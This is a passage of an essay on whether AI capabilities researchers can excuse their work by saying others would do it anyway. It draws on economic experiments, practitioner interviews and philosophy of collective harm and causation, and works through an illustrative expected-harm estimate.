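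A control group got no further information. A second group read neutral facts, including that seats were still available and that other people faced the same decision. A third group read those facts and the replacement excuse, that the flight would leave anyway and someone else might take the seat. A fourth read the facts and a "waste excuse", that the seat might stay empty. The table shows, in percentage points, how the share of each group choosing the cheaper, dirtier product differed from the control group's.

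| Choice | Neutral facts | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shirt | +4.6 (borderline) | +7.2 | +12.2 |
| Apples from New Zealand | no clear effect | no clear effect | +8.2 |
| Flight | no clear effect | +6.7 | +12.4 |

The replacement excuse made people more selfish in two of the three cases. But its effect was not significantly larger than that of the neutral facts alone, so the excuse itself may have added little. The waste excuse clearly added to the effect of the neutral facts in all three cases. It may have worked better because it gives people a reason to think the selfish choice does some good.

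This experiment can separate the two mechanisms better than it seems to. Someone else might take the imaginary seat, but only the participant could take the €25 and cancel the donation. If the replacement excuse moved people here, it was because they felt less responsible or confused the story with the real stakes, not because their choice was harmless. The weak result therefore suggests that the excuse influences people much less when it is merely stated than when it is true.

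Danzer and Holzmann's preliminary draft also reported that the excuse raised people's estimates of how many others would choose the flight and, less certainly, the shirt. In the final analysis, only the effect for the flight remains, at 3.6 percentage points. The waste excuse raised the estimates for all three products, by 4.0 to 5.8 points. People may have exaggerated how selfish others are to feel better about their own choice, though Falk and colleagues found no sign of this in Bonn.

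Another experiment in the dissertation again involved real replacement. People could buy up to two products, each of which earned them money and caused emissions. Some were the only buyer, while others knew that a second buyer could take whatever they left. Total purchases were higher with a second buyer, but mainly because the second buyers bought the leftovers. The first buyers made little use of the excuse, and participants thought it less acceptable to buy everything when someone else was waiting. Consideration for the next buyer may have counteracted the excuse.

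Holzmann also let participants vote on a carbon price. When the revenue went to the state budget, support was about five percentage points lower among those who shared the market. There was no clear difference when it went to the participants or to environmental projects. Those who shared the market were therefore no more willing to support a rule that binds everyone, although people who think they can't change an outcome alone might be expected to welcome one.

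### When a norm condemns the act

The first buyers' restraint fits the idea that people are less ready to use the replacement excuse when a social norm clearly condemns what they are about to do. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir, economists in Zurich, have tested this idea in a series of experiments.

Bartling and Özdemir have become more careful over time about whether a clear norm limits the effect of the excuse. In the abstract for a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling reported that being replaceable makes no difference if there is a clear norm against an action, and that people then behave as if they were looking only at their own conduct. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, described "a clear pattern" in which people don't use the excuse if a norm classifies the selfish act as immoral, but are more inclined to act selfishly if no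 norm exists and someone else could do it instead. In the article published under the same title, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

The published wording is safer to rely on. In these experiments the norm is tied to the action, and an action that most people condemn probably differs from one they tolerate in other ways too, such as how much harm it does. Any of those differences could also affect how people respond to the excuse.

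Ziegler and colleagues' result is harder to fit with the idea. Four-fifths of their participants recognised a norm against taking money from a vaccine charity, but it hardly restrained anyone in the unlimited market. Perhaps people obey a norm less once they see others breaking it. Another possible reason comes from the model of the eight mice, where the decision depends on how likely the others are to refuse. A norm changes this only if people expect others to follow it.

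Holzmann's participants guessed that 53% of people would choose the flight, when only 35% did. Telling some of them a week or two later how people had really chosen did not undo the effect of the waste excuse on their choices. Ziegler and colleagues' traders did respond to information about others, perhaps because other people's choices affected what a trader could achieve by holding back. In Holzmann's study, other people's choices did not affect whether a participant triggered a donation. If that explains the difference, information about others matters mainly when people can use it to judge whether their own refusal would make a difference.

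### What people who build AI say

Researchers have interviewed mostly AI practitioners in ordinary technical jobs about responsibility. In 2020 Will Orr and Jenny Davis published interviews with 21 practitioners in Australia. The practitioners accepted some ethical responsibility but described it as limited. They assigned the rest to the organisations and lawmakers who set the terms of their work, to the users of the finished product, and to AI systems that develop in ways their makers don't control.

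David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Engineers usually build a system from components that other people made, then pass it on to others who adapt it. Many of the interviewees thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer, and left those questions to people earlier or later in the chain.

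Passing responsibility along is mostly different from the replacement excuse. An engineer who says the customer is responsible for how a face-recognition system is used isn't claiming that someone else would have built it, and may even agree that the system does harm and wouldn't exist without the engineer's work. Passing responsibility along is therefore closer to feeling less responsible than to believing one's work is harmless, and evidence about replaceability won't change it much.

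In 2022, Widder, Nafus and two colleagues found something closer to the excuse in an open-source project for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people. Contributors often believed that the technology was neutral and was coming anyway, and this shaped what they thought they were responsible for and what they thought they could do about it. Leo Gao's remark in July 2026 that no actor will stop unilaterally has a similar structure, although he was arguing for a joint effort to slow down.

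Interviews can show which reasons people give, but not what they would have done without those reasons. An engineer who thinks ethics is the customer's job might have built the same system without that belief and felt worse about it. The experiments can show whether the excuse changes what people do, but only for people choosing between a mouse's life and €10.

### From ten euros to a career

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to AI careers. A job at a frontier lab pays far more than €10, which gives people a stronger motive to find an excuse, but the possible harm is also far greater, so they have more reason to reject the excuse. We don't know which matters more.

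The experiments also leave out most of what makes a researcher's decision difficult. Participants knew for certain that the mouse would die, whereas capabilities researchers disagree about how likely AI is to do great harm, and many expect their work to do much good. A researcher's employer is public knowledge, while participants collected their pay in sealed envelopes. Participants also decided only once or a few times, but a researcher can decide to stay every day for years and get used to it.

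In the groups Falk and colleagues studied, one selfish person was enough to cause the whole harm. Capabilities research rarely works like this. If a quarter of a researcher's work goes undone when they leave, their decision makes a difference even though the lab carries on. The groups are a better model of companies trying to stop together, where any one company can ruin the effort.

People at frontier labs also chose to work there. Those who would never accept the excuse may have turned the job down or already left. Falk and colleagues found that one in seven people refuse whatever others do, but the share inside a lab could be far lower. The excuse would then look very persuasive there, even if it had changed few people's minds.

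The direction of the effect probably does carry over. Many people who would refuse to do harm alone will do it if they believe that others would do it anyway, and in Bonn they did it more often after seeing a first attempt at restraint fail. This matters because, over the past year, AI companies have publicly endorsed a slower pace but mostly carried on as before. A researcher who watches one such effort fail has a reason to expect the next one to fail too.

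If Bartling and Özdemir are right, how much the excuse influences researchers may depend on whether their field has a clear norm against what they are doing. Capabilities research has no such norm, and even the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* did not call anyone's present work wrong or ask colleagues to refuse it. Biologists do have a norm against heritable gene editing, and in 2018 few of them would have accepted the excuse that somebody else would soon have edited a baby.

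AI researchers may find it easier to agree on a narrower norm than one against capabilities research, such as refusing to train a model that helps to build its successor until outsiders have tested it. But the behaviour of Ziegler and colleagues' traders suggests that agreement won't be enough. Most of them recognised the norm, yet most traded anyway, largely because they expected others to. A researcher asked to refuse such a training run would need some reason to think that researchers at other labs would refuse too.

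## Does a tiny contribution to a large harm count?

In the field of 5,000 researchers imagined above, a year of one person's work brings advanced AI forward by about 13 minutes, allowing for partial replacement. A researcher who accepts this has to admit that their work makes some difference, but can still say that 13 minutes is too little to matter, even if the technology turns out to be a disaster.

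Philosophers have argued about claims like this for decades, and Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* sorts their replies into two groups. Some philosophers argue that the single act does make a difference, or might. Others accept that it makes none and look for another reason not to do it. Since 13 minutes is a difference, we can begin with philosophers who think small differences and small chances count.

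### Ten thousand beans

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if their country did no such research, but says that someone else will do it if they don't. Glover distinguishes this excuse from the weaker one that a person's act makes only a slight difference, which he thinks often fails.

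The claim that a tiny contribution doesn't count sometimes fails because people compare the act with the wrong thing. Saving one life by giving to charity is just as important when millions of others will stay hungry, even if the gift then feels insignificant. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, gives Glover's English name for this mistake, a "size illusion". Likewise, the effect of 13 minutes doesn't depend on how many decades people have spent developing AI, even if 13 minutes seems trivial beside them.

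Other contributions really are small for everyone they affect. Glover imagines someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage, when everyone is supposed to be saving electricity. The heater may cause the whole community to lose power for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody will notice, so this may seem harmless.

Glover's bandit example shows what goes wrong if we ignore contributions too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits attack a village where a hundred defenceless people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they plan to do it again, but they now have moral doubts. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and the pleasure of eating a single bean is too small for anyone to notice, so one bandit suggests that each of them take one bean from every bowl. They do this, and no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but all the bowls end up empty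 and each bandit eats a hundred beans, the same as the week before.

Glover concludes that we should accept what he calls the principle of divisibility. If a harm is a matter of degree, and a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, then I have caused a hundredth of it. He doesn't apply this to elections, because winning is all or nothing, and a voter who doesn't change the result has had no effect on who won.

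Glover is also inclined to make an exception. Suppose I am the only person in the country who ignores the request to save electricity. My hundredth of a second then doesn't combine with anyone else's to make a noticeable difference, and Glover would count it as zero. So the same act does harm only if many other people do it too. He thinks this seems paradoxical only to those who assume that the effects of an act never depend on what other people do. Capabilities researchers can't easily use this exception, since thousands of them are adding to the same progress.

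Dividing up a total is riskier when contributors can stand in for one another. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of five people who together save 25 lives when four would have been enough. An equal division credits each of them with five lives. One of them might therefore stay with the group instead of saving one person elsewhere, even though the other four could have saved all 25 without help. The principle of divisibility works for the beans because each bandit takes something from the villagers whatever the other bandits do. Where that isn't so, we have to use the marginal contribution.

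### Drops of water and harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) devotes a chapter to five mistakes people make when judging the moral importance of what they do. Two of them are ignoring very small effects and ignoring imperceptible ones.

Parfit adapts an example of Glover's. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will take it to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that a man who will drink at least a tenth of a pint can't feel the effect of an extra thousandth.

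Suppose that a hundred people have already poured in their pints, and that pain can't lessen unless the person in pain could notice. Then the next pint doesn't lessen anyone's pain, and neither does any later one, up to the thousandth. It follows that the men would be in at least as much pain after drinking a whole pint as after drinking a tenth of one, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that pain can become slightly better or worse without the person noticing. People make small mistakes about their other experiences, and he sees no reason why they couldn't make them about pain.

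Parfit's best-known example is about torturers. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thinks that each of these "harmless torturers" acts just as wrongly as before.

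Parfit was less certain about a torturer who acts alone. In this case, only one of the thousand torturers turns up for work one morning, and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. Their pain is about as bad as if each switch had been turned 500 times. The torturer presses the button once. Parfit was inclined to call this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed. He therefore preferred to condemn the thousand torturers for what they do together, which is a separate argument from the one about small effects.

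Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances. By one estimate, a voter in a large, closely contested American state had about one chance in 100 million of deciding a presidential election. The country had about 200 million people at the time. If the better candidate would benefit them by an average amount b, the expected benefit of one vote is

(1/100 million) × 200 million × b = 2b

For someone who cares about everyone equally, voting is therefore worthwhile if b is more than half of what the voter gives up to vote, because the tiny chance of changing the result and the huge number of people affected roughly cancel out.

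Nuclear engineers also have to take such chances seriously. Suppose each of a reactor's many components has a one-in-a-million chance a day of failing and causing a catastrophe. An engineer who ignored chances that small would approve every component. With many reactors running, it wouldn't take many days to reach a million such chances, and a catastrophe would follow fairly soon.

Parfit suggests that people make these mistakes because their moral habits suit small communities. In a village, a person who does great harm nearly always gives somebody good reason to resent it. Someone whose work slightly harms each of millions of people may give none of them much reason to complain, even if the total harm is enormous.

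### One crate for every 25 chickens

Some harms happen suddenly, once enough people have contributed. In these threshold cases, most contributions change nothing. Kagan argues that people should still refrain from contributing, because they can't tell beforehand whether their own act will make a difference.

His main example is a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens. Kagan assumes that each chicken suffers more than its buyer gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. The butcher doesn't react to every sale, but orders another crate of 25 whenever he has sold about 25 chickens. A customer can say, nearly always correctly, that buying one chicken won't affect the order. But if there is a 1 in 25 chance that it will, and the farm then raises and kills 25 more chickens, the expected effect of buying one is

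1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

If a butcher orders 144 chickens after every 144 sales, a single purchase has a 1 in 144 chance of triggering an order for 144 chickens. Whatever the order size, the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken after every sale.

It might seem that only the person who buys the 25th chicken makes a difference. Kagan points out that the day's total matters, not the buyer's place in the queue:

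| Chickens sold, including yours | Crates ordered | Crates ordered if you had not bought one |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 2 | 2 |
| 74 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 3 | 2 |
| 76 | 3 | 3 |

If the shop sells 75 chickens, each of the 75 buyers made a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer without them. If it sells 67, no buyer made a difference, not even the person who bought the 50th chicken and set off the second order, because the next customer would have set it off instead. A customer who knows nothing about the day's total has no reason to think that any remainder after dividing it by 25 is more likely than another, so the chance that their purchase makes a difference is still 1 in 25.

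We can do without the crates altogether. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose that n people can each flip a switch, and let H(k) be the total harm if k of them do. If I think that the number of other people who flip theirs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1, then the expected harm that I add by flipping mine is

[H(1) + H(2) + … + H(n)]/n − [H(0) + H(1) + … + H(n − 1)]/n = [H(n) − H(0)]/n

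The middle terms cancel, so my expected effect equals the average effect, which is the total harm divided by the number of people. This holds wherever the thresholds are and however many there are.

The result depends on not knowing what the others will do. Kagan imagines that a group telephones him with proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. If he buys the 67th, he can be certain that no chicken will suffer for it. He accepts that someone who judges acts only by their consequences would then have no objection, apart from side effects such as encouraging other people to eat chicken. A researcher who is sure that their own work will make no difference is claiming to know with similar certainty what others will do.

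Not everyone would excuse the 67th buyer. Mattias Gunnemyr, a Swedish philosopher, argues in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) that an act can matter even if it doesn't change whether a harm happens, because it can bring the harm closer. For example, the 67th sale leaves the butcher eight sales away from another crate instead of nine.

### Harms with no sharp trigger

Kagan thinks all such cases are threshold cases, including the torturers'. Suppose we ask the victim "Are you in pain?" at every setting of the machine, from 0 to 1,000. The victim says no at 0 and yes at 1,000, so the answer must change at some setting, if only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one. Since the victim is only reporting how it feels, Kagan concludes that at least two neighbouring settings must feel different. Each torturer then has some chance of causing that difference.

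Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year, and Hedden reports several of her objections. Damage to the body, for example, could change the victim's answer without changing the pain. Even if two neighbouring settings do feel different, Kagan hasn't shown that the higher one feels worse. Nefsky also thinks he dismisses the sorites paradox too quickly. In this old puzzle, adding one grain of sand never seems to create a heap, yet if you add enough grains you get one.

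She gives an example that doesn't involve feelings. An international committee has to divide a supply of clean water between two poor communities with equal claims to it. The fair division is roughly half each. Giving one side a few more drops doesn't make the division any less fair, but if the committee keeps moving drops from one side to the other, the division ends up very unfair.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Kagan or Nefsky is right. *What Is the Point of Helping?*, a later paper, calls Kagan's approach "untenable" for the reasons Nefsky gave. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument, but points out that they don't make his conclusion false. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every such case.

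Hedden reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the victim's reports. If Ann is exactly as tall as Ben, and Ben is exactly as tall as Carl, then Ann is exactly as tall as Carl, and "exactly as painful as" works the same way. So if every setting of the machine were exactly as painful as the one before it, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0. It isn't, so at least one setting must differ in painfulness from the one before it, whether or not the victim can tell, just as two objects can differ in temperature when a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The same reasoning applies to "exactly as fair as", so moving a few drops must sometimes make the division of the water slightly less fair.

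This seems right about pain, but Hedden admits that some harms are harder to rank. A job in philosophy may be neither better nor worse than a job in journalism. The two aren't exactly equal either, because then an extra $100 in salary would make the philosophy job better, and it doesn't. Philosophers call such options "on a par". If outcomes can be on a par, a long series of small changes might lead from a good outcome to a terrible one even though no single change made things worse. Hedden thinks climate change may be like this, because a little more warming harms some people and helps others.

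Even then, Hedden's cancelling argument gives a reason not to contribute. If I have no idea how many others will flip their switches, flipping mine replaces a 1/n chance of the best outcome with a 1/n chance of the worst, and leaves the chances of all the outcomes in between unchanged. The argument depends on a disputed theory of how to choose between outcomes that are on a par, and Hedden doesn't try to defend that theory fully.

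Some harms from AI could be vague in the way that worries Nefsky. If researchers keep making fake videos slightly more convincing, people may gradually stop trusting real ones, although no single improvement noticeably changes anyone's trust. Her objection is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills people, because surviving and dying aren't separated by a series of imperceptible steps that could leave us unsure whether someone was harmed.

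### When the chance is far below the average

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, accepts that thresholds may exist but disputes the odds that a single contribution will cross one. He imagines Richard, who sells paper T-shirts online and prints 20,000 at the start of each month. Richard always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour buys the rest to burn in a stove. If Richard sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 for the next.

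One customer would have an expected effect of one extra T-shirt only if there were a 1 in 5,000 chance that Richard sells exactly 18,001 this month. Anyone who knows his sales figures can see that the chance is far lower, so the expected effect of buying a T-shirt is practically zero. Kagan's calculation goes wrong here because the customer has good evidence that sales will be far from the threshold.

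The experiment with eight people and eight mice shows the same gap with real choices. The average effect was one mouse per person. But each person had about a 0.2% chance of being decisive, so the expected effect of taking the money was 0.002 × 8, or 0.016 mice, about a sixtieth of the average.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's business than Kagan's butcher. Wholesalers and supermarkets always have some meat that goes out of date, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. This slack doesn't have to be large. If every stage between the shop and the farm reliably has some, it will almost certainly absorb the effect of one customer's purchase.

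Kagan could reply that when a purchase does get through, its effect will be correspondingly larger. Budolfson doubts this. Even if one purchase somehow raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would hardly change the size of their herds, because they tend to raise as many animals as their land and budget allow. The effect therefore doesn't grow enough to make up for the lower chance of having one. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about Nefsky's survey of the debate, reports that she also draws on Budolfson's buffers to question arguments from tiny chances.

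Hedden accepts that there are buffers but thinks they mostly move the thresholds farther apart, which Kagan's calculation already allows for. To the point about ranchers, he replies that lower profits this year leave them with less to spend on next year's herd, and may persuade some of them to raise sheep instead. One purchase is unlikely to cause these effects, but they would be large if it did.

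Hedden also thinks that Budolfson overestimates what people know. Richard's customer knows his sales figures and the exact number that would make him print more. To be equally sure about chickens, a shopper would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how many chickens everyone else will buy, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds. He concedes that no proof can work whatever the evidence, because someone with good reason to believe they were nowhere near a threshold would have an expected effect close to zero.

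Hedden adds that buying a chicken may be wrong even if Budolfson is largely right about the odds. Suppose that buying one leads to only 0.01 extra chickens in expectation, a hundredth of the average. By Kagan's standard, the purchase is still wrong if the suffering of one chicken outweighs the extra pleasure people get from eating a hundred. So a buffer may remove most of a person's expected effect and still leave enough to matter if the harm is large enough.

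### Buffers in an AI lab

Saving 13 minutes can affect when a model is released, even if the lab follows a fixed schedule. Suppose a lab releases new models only on Tuesdays at noon. If a model is ready on a Thursday afternoon, having it ready 13 minutes earlier doesn't change its release date. But occasionally, the 13 minutes saved will mean that a model is ready just before noon on a Tuesday instead of just after, so it is released a week earlier.

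A week has 10,080 minutes. If the model is equally likely to be ready at any point in the week, there is a chance of 13 in 10,080, or about 1 in 775, that the extra 13 minutes bring the release forward by a week. The expected effect is

13/10,080 × 10,080 minutes = 13 minutes

The calendar is the butcher's crate again, and a fixed release day doesn't reduce the expected effect at all.

Now suppose the lab works more like Richard. It finishes every model a month early and holds it until a release date it announced long before. A researcher who knows this can be almost certain that 13 minutes won't change the release date. But the engineers who finish early can start on the next model early, and their colleagues can use the finished one in their research in the meantime. As with the ranchers, an effect that disappears this month may return later. It disappears for good only if every later stage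 has enough slack too.

Researchers can sometimes know more about whether their contribution made a difference than someone buying a chicken can. If a lab abandons Ines's project before anyone uses it, and nobody learns anything from it, she can say afterwards that it brought AI no closer, though she couldn't have said so when she started. Few researchers whose work goes into the next model have good evidence that all the effects of their work will disappear.

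### What 13 minutes could cost

We can estimate the harm that might result if advanced AI arrives 13 minutes earlier, again using invented inputs. Suppose that if it arrives a year earlier, the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people rises by one percentage point, and that smaller speedups add proportionally less risk.

- Thirteen minutes is about 1/40,000 of a year.
- It therefore adds about 0.01 × 1/40,000 to the probability of the catastrophe, or 1 in 4 million.
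- The expected loss is 8 billion × 1/4,000,000, or about 2,000 lives.

A researcher who works 2,000 hours a year would be costing about one life an hour in expectation.

The 2,000 deaths are an expected value. A year of that researcher's work has a 1 in 4 million chance of making the difference, and if it does, everyone dies. That chance is a quarter of the one that Parfit's engineers shouldn't ignore, and 25 times the chance that one vote decides the election. Both of his reasons for counting small chances apply, because everyone could die and thousands of researchers take the same chance every year.

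A catastrophe could depend on 13 minutes if it depends on whether researchers finish a safety technique before a lab starts running a dangerous model. Nobody knows which will come first or by how much, so there is a small chance that they will come within 13 minutes of each other. If a whole year's acceleration adds one percentage point of risk, the 13-minute periods that make up the year must together add that percentage point. We have no reason to think that any particular 13 minutes adds much more or much less than its share.

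Budolfson's objection would apply to someone who knew that safety research was many years ahead of what was needed, or many years behind. Like Richard's customer, they would be far from any threshold and could put the added risk of catastrophe at nearly zero. But if they were sure that AI would kill everyone whenever it arrived, bringing it forward by 13 minutes would still take 13 minutes of life from each person. Across 8 billion people, that adds up to about 200,000 years, just as taking one bean from every bowl adds up to a large theft.

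The estimate also leaves a lot of room for error. If a year's acceleration adds only a hundredth of a percentage point to the risk, the expected loss is still about 20 lives. If the one percentage point is right but buffers absorb 99% of the effect, the expected loss is again about 20. Without buffers, it would fall to one life only if a year's acceleration added about 1 in 200,000 to the risk.

Dividing the field's harm equally among researchers would give a larger number than the marginal estimate of 2,000 deaths. Under the same assumptions, bringing AI forward by a full year causes 80 million expected deaths. If a year's work by 5,000 researchers does that, an equal share is 16,000 deaths each. The marginal estimate is an eighth of this because it allows for duplicated work and partial replacement. A researcher can fairly object to the 16,000 figure, for the same reason that one of the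 five rescuers shouldn't claim credit for five lives, but that objection doesn't apply to the 2,000.

Someone who expects earlier AI to make the world safer can run the same calculation with the opposite sign. Suppose they think AI would help people prevent pandemics and nuclear war, and that getting it a year earlier would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A year of one researcher's work would then save about 2,000 lives in expectation, so the researcher would not need an excuse for doing it.

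Many people in the field expect AI to bring both benefits and risks. Suppose that AI, once it arrives, will prevent 10 million deaths from disease every year. Having it 13 minutes earlier then saves about 250 lives. If speeding it up by a year also adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the expected loss from those 13 minutes is about 200 lives, and the work saves 50 overall. If it adds 0.2 points, the expected loss is about 400 lives, and the work causes 150 more deaths than it prevents. Two researchers who differ only on that tenth of a percentage point would therefore disagree about whether the work saves lives overall.

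Nobody can measure the risk finely enough to calculate which of them is right. But the arithmetic shows that they can't settle the matter by pointing out how small their part is. If the benefits and risks balanced exactly, a researcher's expected effect would be zero, but so would the whole field's.

Kagan's standard is about which acts to avoid, and its implications for blame are less clear. Almost every researcher who adds a 1 in 4 million chance of catastrophe will cause no catastrophe. Kagan notes that in his threshold cases, most acts with bad expected effects have good results overall, and he leaves open exactly what justifies condemning them. A researcher who should have refused the work because it would cause 2,000 deaths in expectation is not obviously as blameworthy as someone who knowingly kills 2,000 people.

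## When someone else really would have done it

The estimate of 2,000 deaths assumed that some of a researcher's work would go undone without them. Suppose instead that Ines finds a method that makes training much cheaper, and that Tom, at another lab, was certain to produce the same method on the same day if she didn't. Without her, labs would have built the same models, and the same people would have suffered the same harm at the same time. Her counterfactual difference is zero, so the first premise of the replacement excuse, that her work made no difference to the harm, is true. Whether she is responsible depends on the second premise, that people are responsible only for the difference they make.

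### Two shooters, and a shooter with a backup

Ana and Bruno both want Victor dead. In one version of the story, they shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. This is overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause and would still have happened without one of them.

In the other version, only Ana shoots. Bruno stands beside her with a loaded gun, and if she hadn't fired, he would have fired at the same instant. This is called preemption, in which one cause produces the outcome but a backup would have produced it otherwise.

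Lawyers often identify causes with the "but for" test, asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the act. The test works well in ordinary cases but fails in both of these. When Ana and Bruno both fire, Victor would have died without Ana's bullet and also without Bruno's, so by this test neither of them caused his death. When only Ana fires, Victor would still have died without her shot, so by the same test she didn't cause his death, although hers was the only bullet. People who infer "I didn't cause it" from "it would have happened anyway" are relying on the but-for test in the kind of case where it gives the wrong answer.

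Replaceable research usually resembles preemption, as when Ines did the work and Tom did something else once he heard about it. Research comes closer to overdetermination when two groups finish separately and others build on both results, as could happen with the reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot released on the same day. The difference matters for blame. We can at least blame both Ana and Bruno for shooting if they both fire, but if only Ana fires, either she is responsible for Victor's death or nobody is.

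### The NESS test

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). To apply the test, we list some conditions that actually held and together guaranteed the outcome, then remove the act from the list. If the remaining conditions no longer guarantee the outcome, the act was a cause.

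When both shoot, one such list contains Ana's shot, her good aim and the clear line between her and Victor. Bruno's shot doesn't have to be on it. Without Ana's shot, the other items wouldn't be enough to kill Victor, so she is a cause. Bruno is a cause too, because a similar list contains his shot.

When only Ana shoots, the same list makes her a cause. Bruno's shot can't be on any list, because he never fired. But he was certain to fire if Ana didn't, and that readiness also guaranteed Victor's death, since one of them was bound to shoot. If we put his readiness on a list and then cross it off, the guarantee disappears, which seems to make Bruno a cause as well. Wright answers that a list counts only if the process leading from it to the outcome was actually completed. Bruno's process wasn't, because it required a bullet from his gun.

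Suppose a lab trains a model with Ines's method, and criminals use the model in an attack that kills people. The list contains her method, the lab's chips, its decision to train the model and the criminals' plan. Without her method, the other items would not have been enough for the attack. Tom's version can't replace it on the list, because he never produced it.

| Act or condition | But-for test | NESS test |
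|---|---|---|
| Ana's shot, when Bruno also shoots | Not a cause | Cause |
| Ana's shot, when Bruno is the backup | Not a cause | Cause |
| Bruno's readiness, when only Ana shoots | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Ines's method, when Tom is the backup | Not a cause | Cause |

So Ines can't say that she didn't cause the harm. But under the NESS test, the company that supplied the electricity and the teacher who taught Ines mathematics are also causes. Few people would blame them for the attack, so being a cause isn't enough to make Ines blameworthy.

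### Wrong as one of a set of acts

Parfit accepts that an act harms nobody if someone else would have brought about the same outcome anyway. On his definition, an act harms people only if they would have been harmed less had the agent acted otherwise. He defends the matching claim about benefits with an example. Suppose I can save either one man's life or another man's arm. If I don't save the life, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. I should save the arm. If I counted saving the life as a benefit I had produced, I would choose to do that, and the second man would lose his arm needlessly.

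It follows that when two people shoot a man at once, neither harms him. Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He therefore adds that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The two shooters needn't have a shared plan, or even know about each other. They act wrongly because if neither had fired, the man would have lived.

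This raises the problem of choosing the set. The man would also have lived if the two shooters and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that doesn't make Astaire one of the killers. Parfit's rule is that the people who do the harm together are the smallest set who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

Parfit tests the rule on a poisoning. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. If Y would have killed him even if X hadn't poisoned him, the man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so both belong to the group. But suppose Y kills him only because he is already dying and killing him is the way to save someone else's life. Then Y wouldn't have killed him if X hadn't poisoned him, so X is the only member of the group, and Parfit thinks Y does the right thing.

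"He was going to die anyway" is a good defence for Y in the second version because Y would not have acted if X had not set the harm in motion, and because Y's act did some good. Ines is in a similar position only if she would not have done the work unless Tom was about to do it, and if some good comes of her doing it instead of him.

The rule runs into trouble when more people take part than the outcome needs. Parfit imagines five people whose combined weight on a platform raises a lift and saves a hundred trapped miners, when four would have been enough. The rescue would have failed if any two had stayed away, and there are ten possible pairs, so there is no single smallest group. Parfit responds by looking at what people had reason to believe. Someone who believes that a group of helpers is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. He states this only for benefits, and it is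 hard to see how he could extend it to harms. If he did, someone who believed that a harmful group was already large enough would have no moral reason to stay out of it, and could use the replacement excuse again.

Parfit's rule also gives odd results in cases of preemption. Victor would have lived only if Ana and Bruno had both acted differently, so Bruno belongs to the group that harmed him, although he never fired. That may be fair to Bruno, who was pointing a loaded gun, but Tom may have been working on something harmless, with no idea that he would ever be asked to replace Ines. If a hundred other people would have stepped in after Tom, they all belong to the group too. The rule does imply that Ines acted wrongly, but only by grouping her with people who did nothing. The NESS test handles preemption better because it picks out the person who did the work.

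### Responsible without an alternative

Some people accept that Ines caused the harm but think it's unfair to blame her for something she couldn't have prevented. The principle of alternative possibilities seems to support them. Under this principle, people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked this principle in 1969 with a new kind of example. Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, discusses a later version about voting. Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones shows an inclination to vote for anyone but Obama, the chip will make him decide to vote for Obama. Jones decides on his own to vote for Obama, so the chip does nothing. He couldn't have voted otherwise, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as any other voter, because Black and the chip played no part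 in it.

The main objection, which philosophers call the dilemma defence, concerns how Black could know in time that Jones was about to choose someone else. He needs an earlier sign, such as a furrowed brow. If earlier events determine what Jones will decide, the sign can be reliable. But many defenders of the principle think that nobody is responsible in such a world, and the example assumes without argument that they are wrong. If earlier events don't determine his decision, no sign is infallible, and Jones could still have decided differently, so he had an alternative. Frankfurt's supporters have built many new examples to escape this objection, and the debate continues.

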